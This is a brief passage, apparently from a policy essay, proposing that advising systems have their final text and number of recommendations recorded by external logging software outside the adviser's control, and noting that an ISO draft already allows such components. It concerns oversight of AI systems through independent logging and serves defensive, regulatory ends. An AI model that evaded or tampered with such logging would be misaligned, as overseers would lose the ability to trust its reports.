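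An equivalent rule for advising systems could require the final text and the total number of recommendations to come from software that the adviser doesn't control. The ISO draft already allows for external logging components, so lawmakers could adopt such a rule without waiting for new technology.
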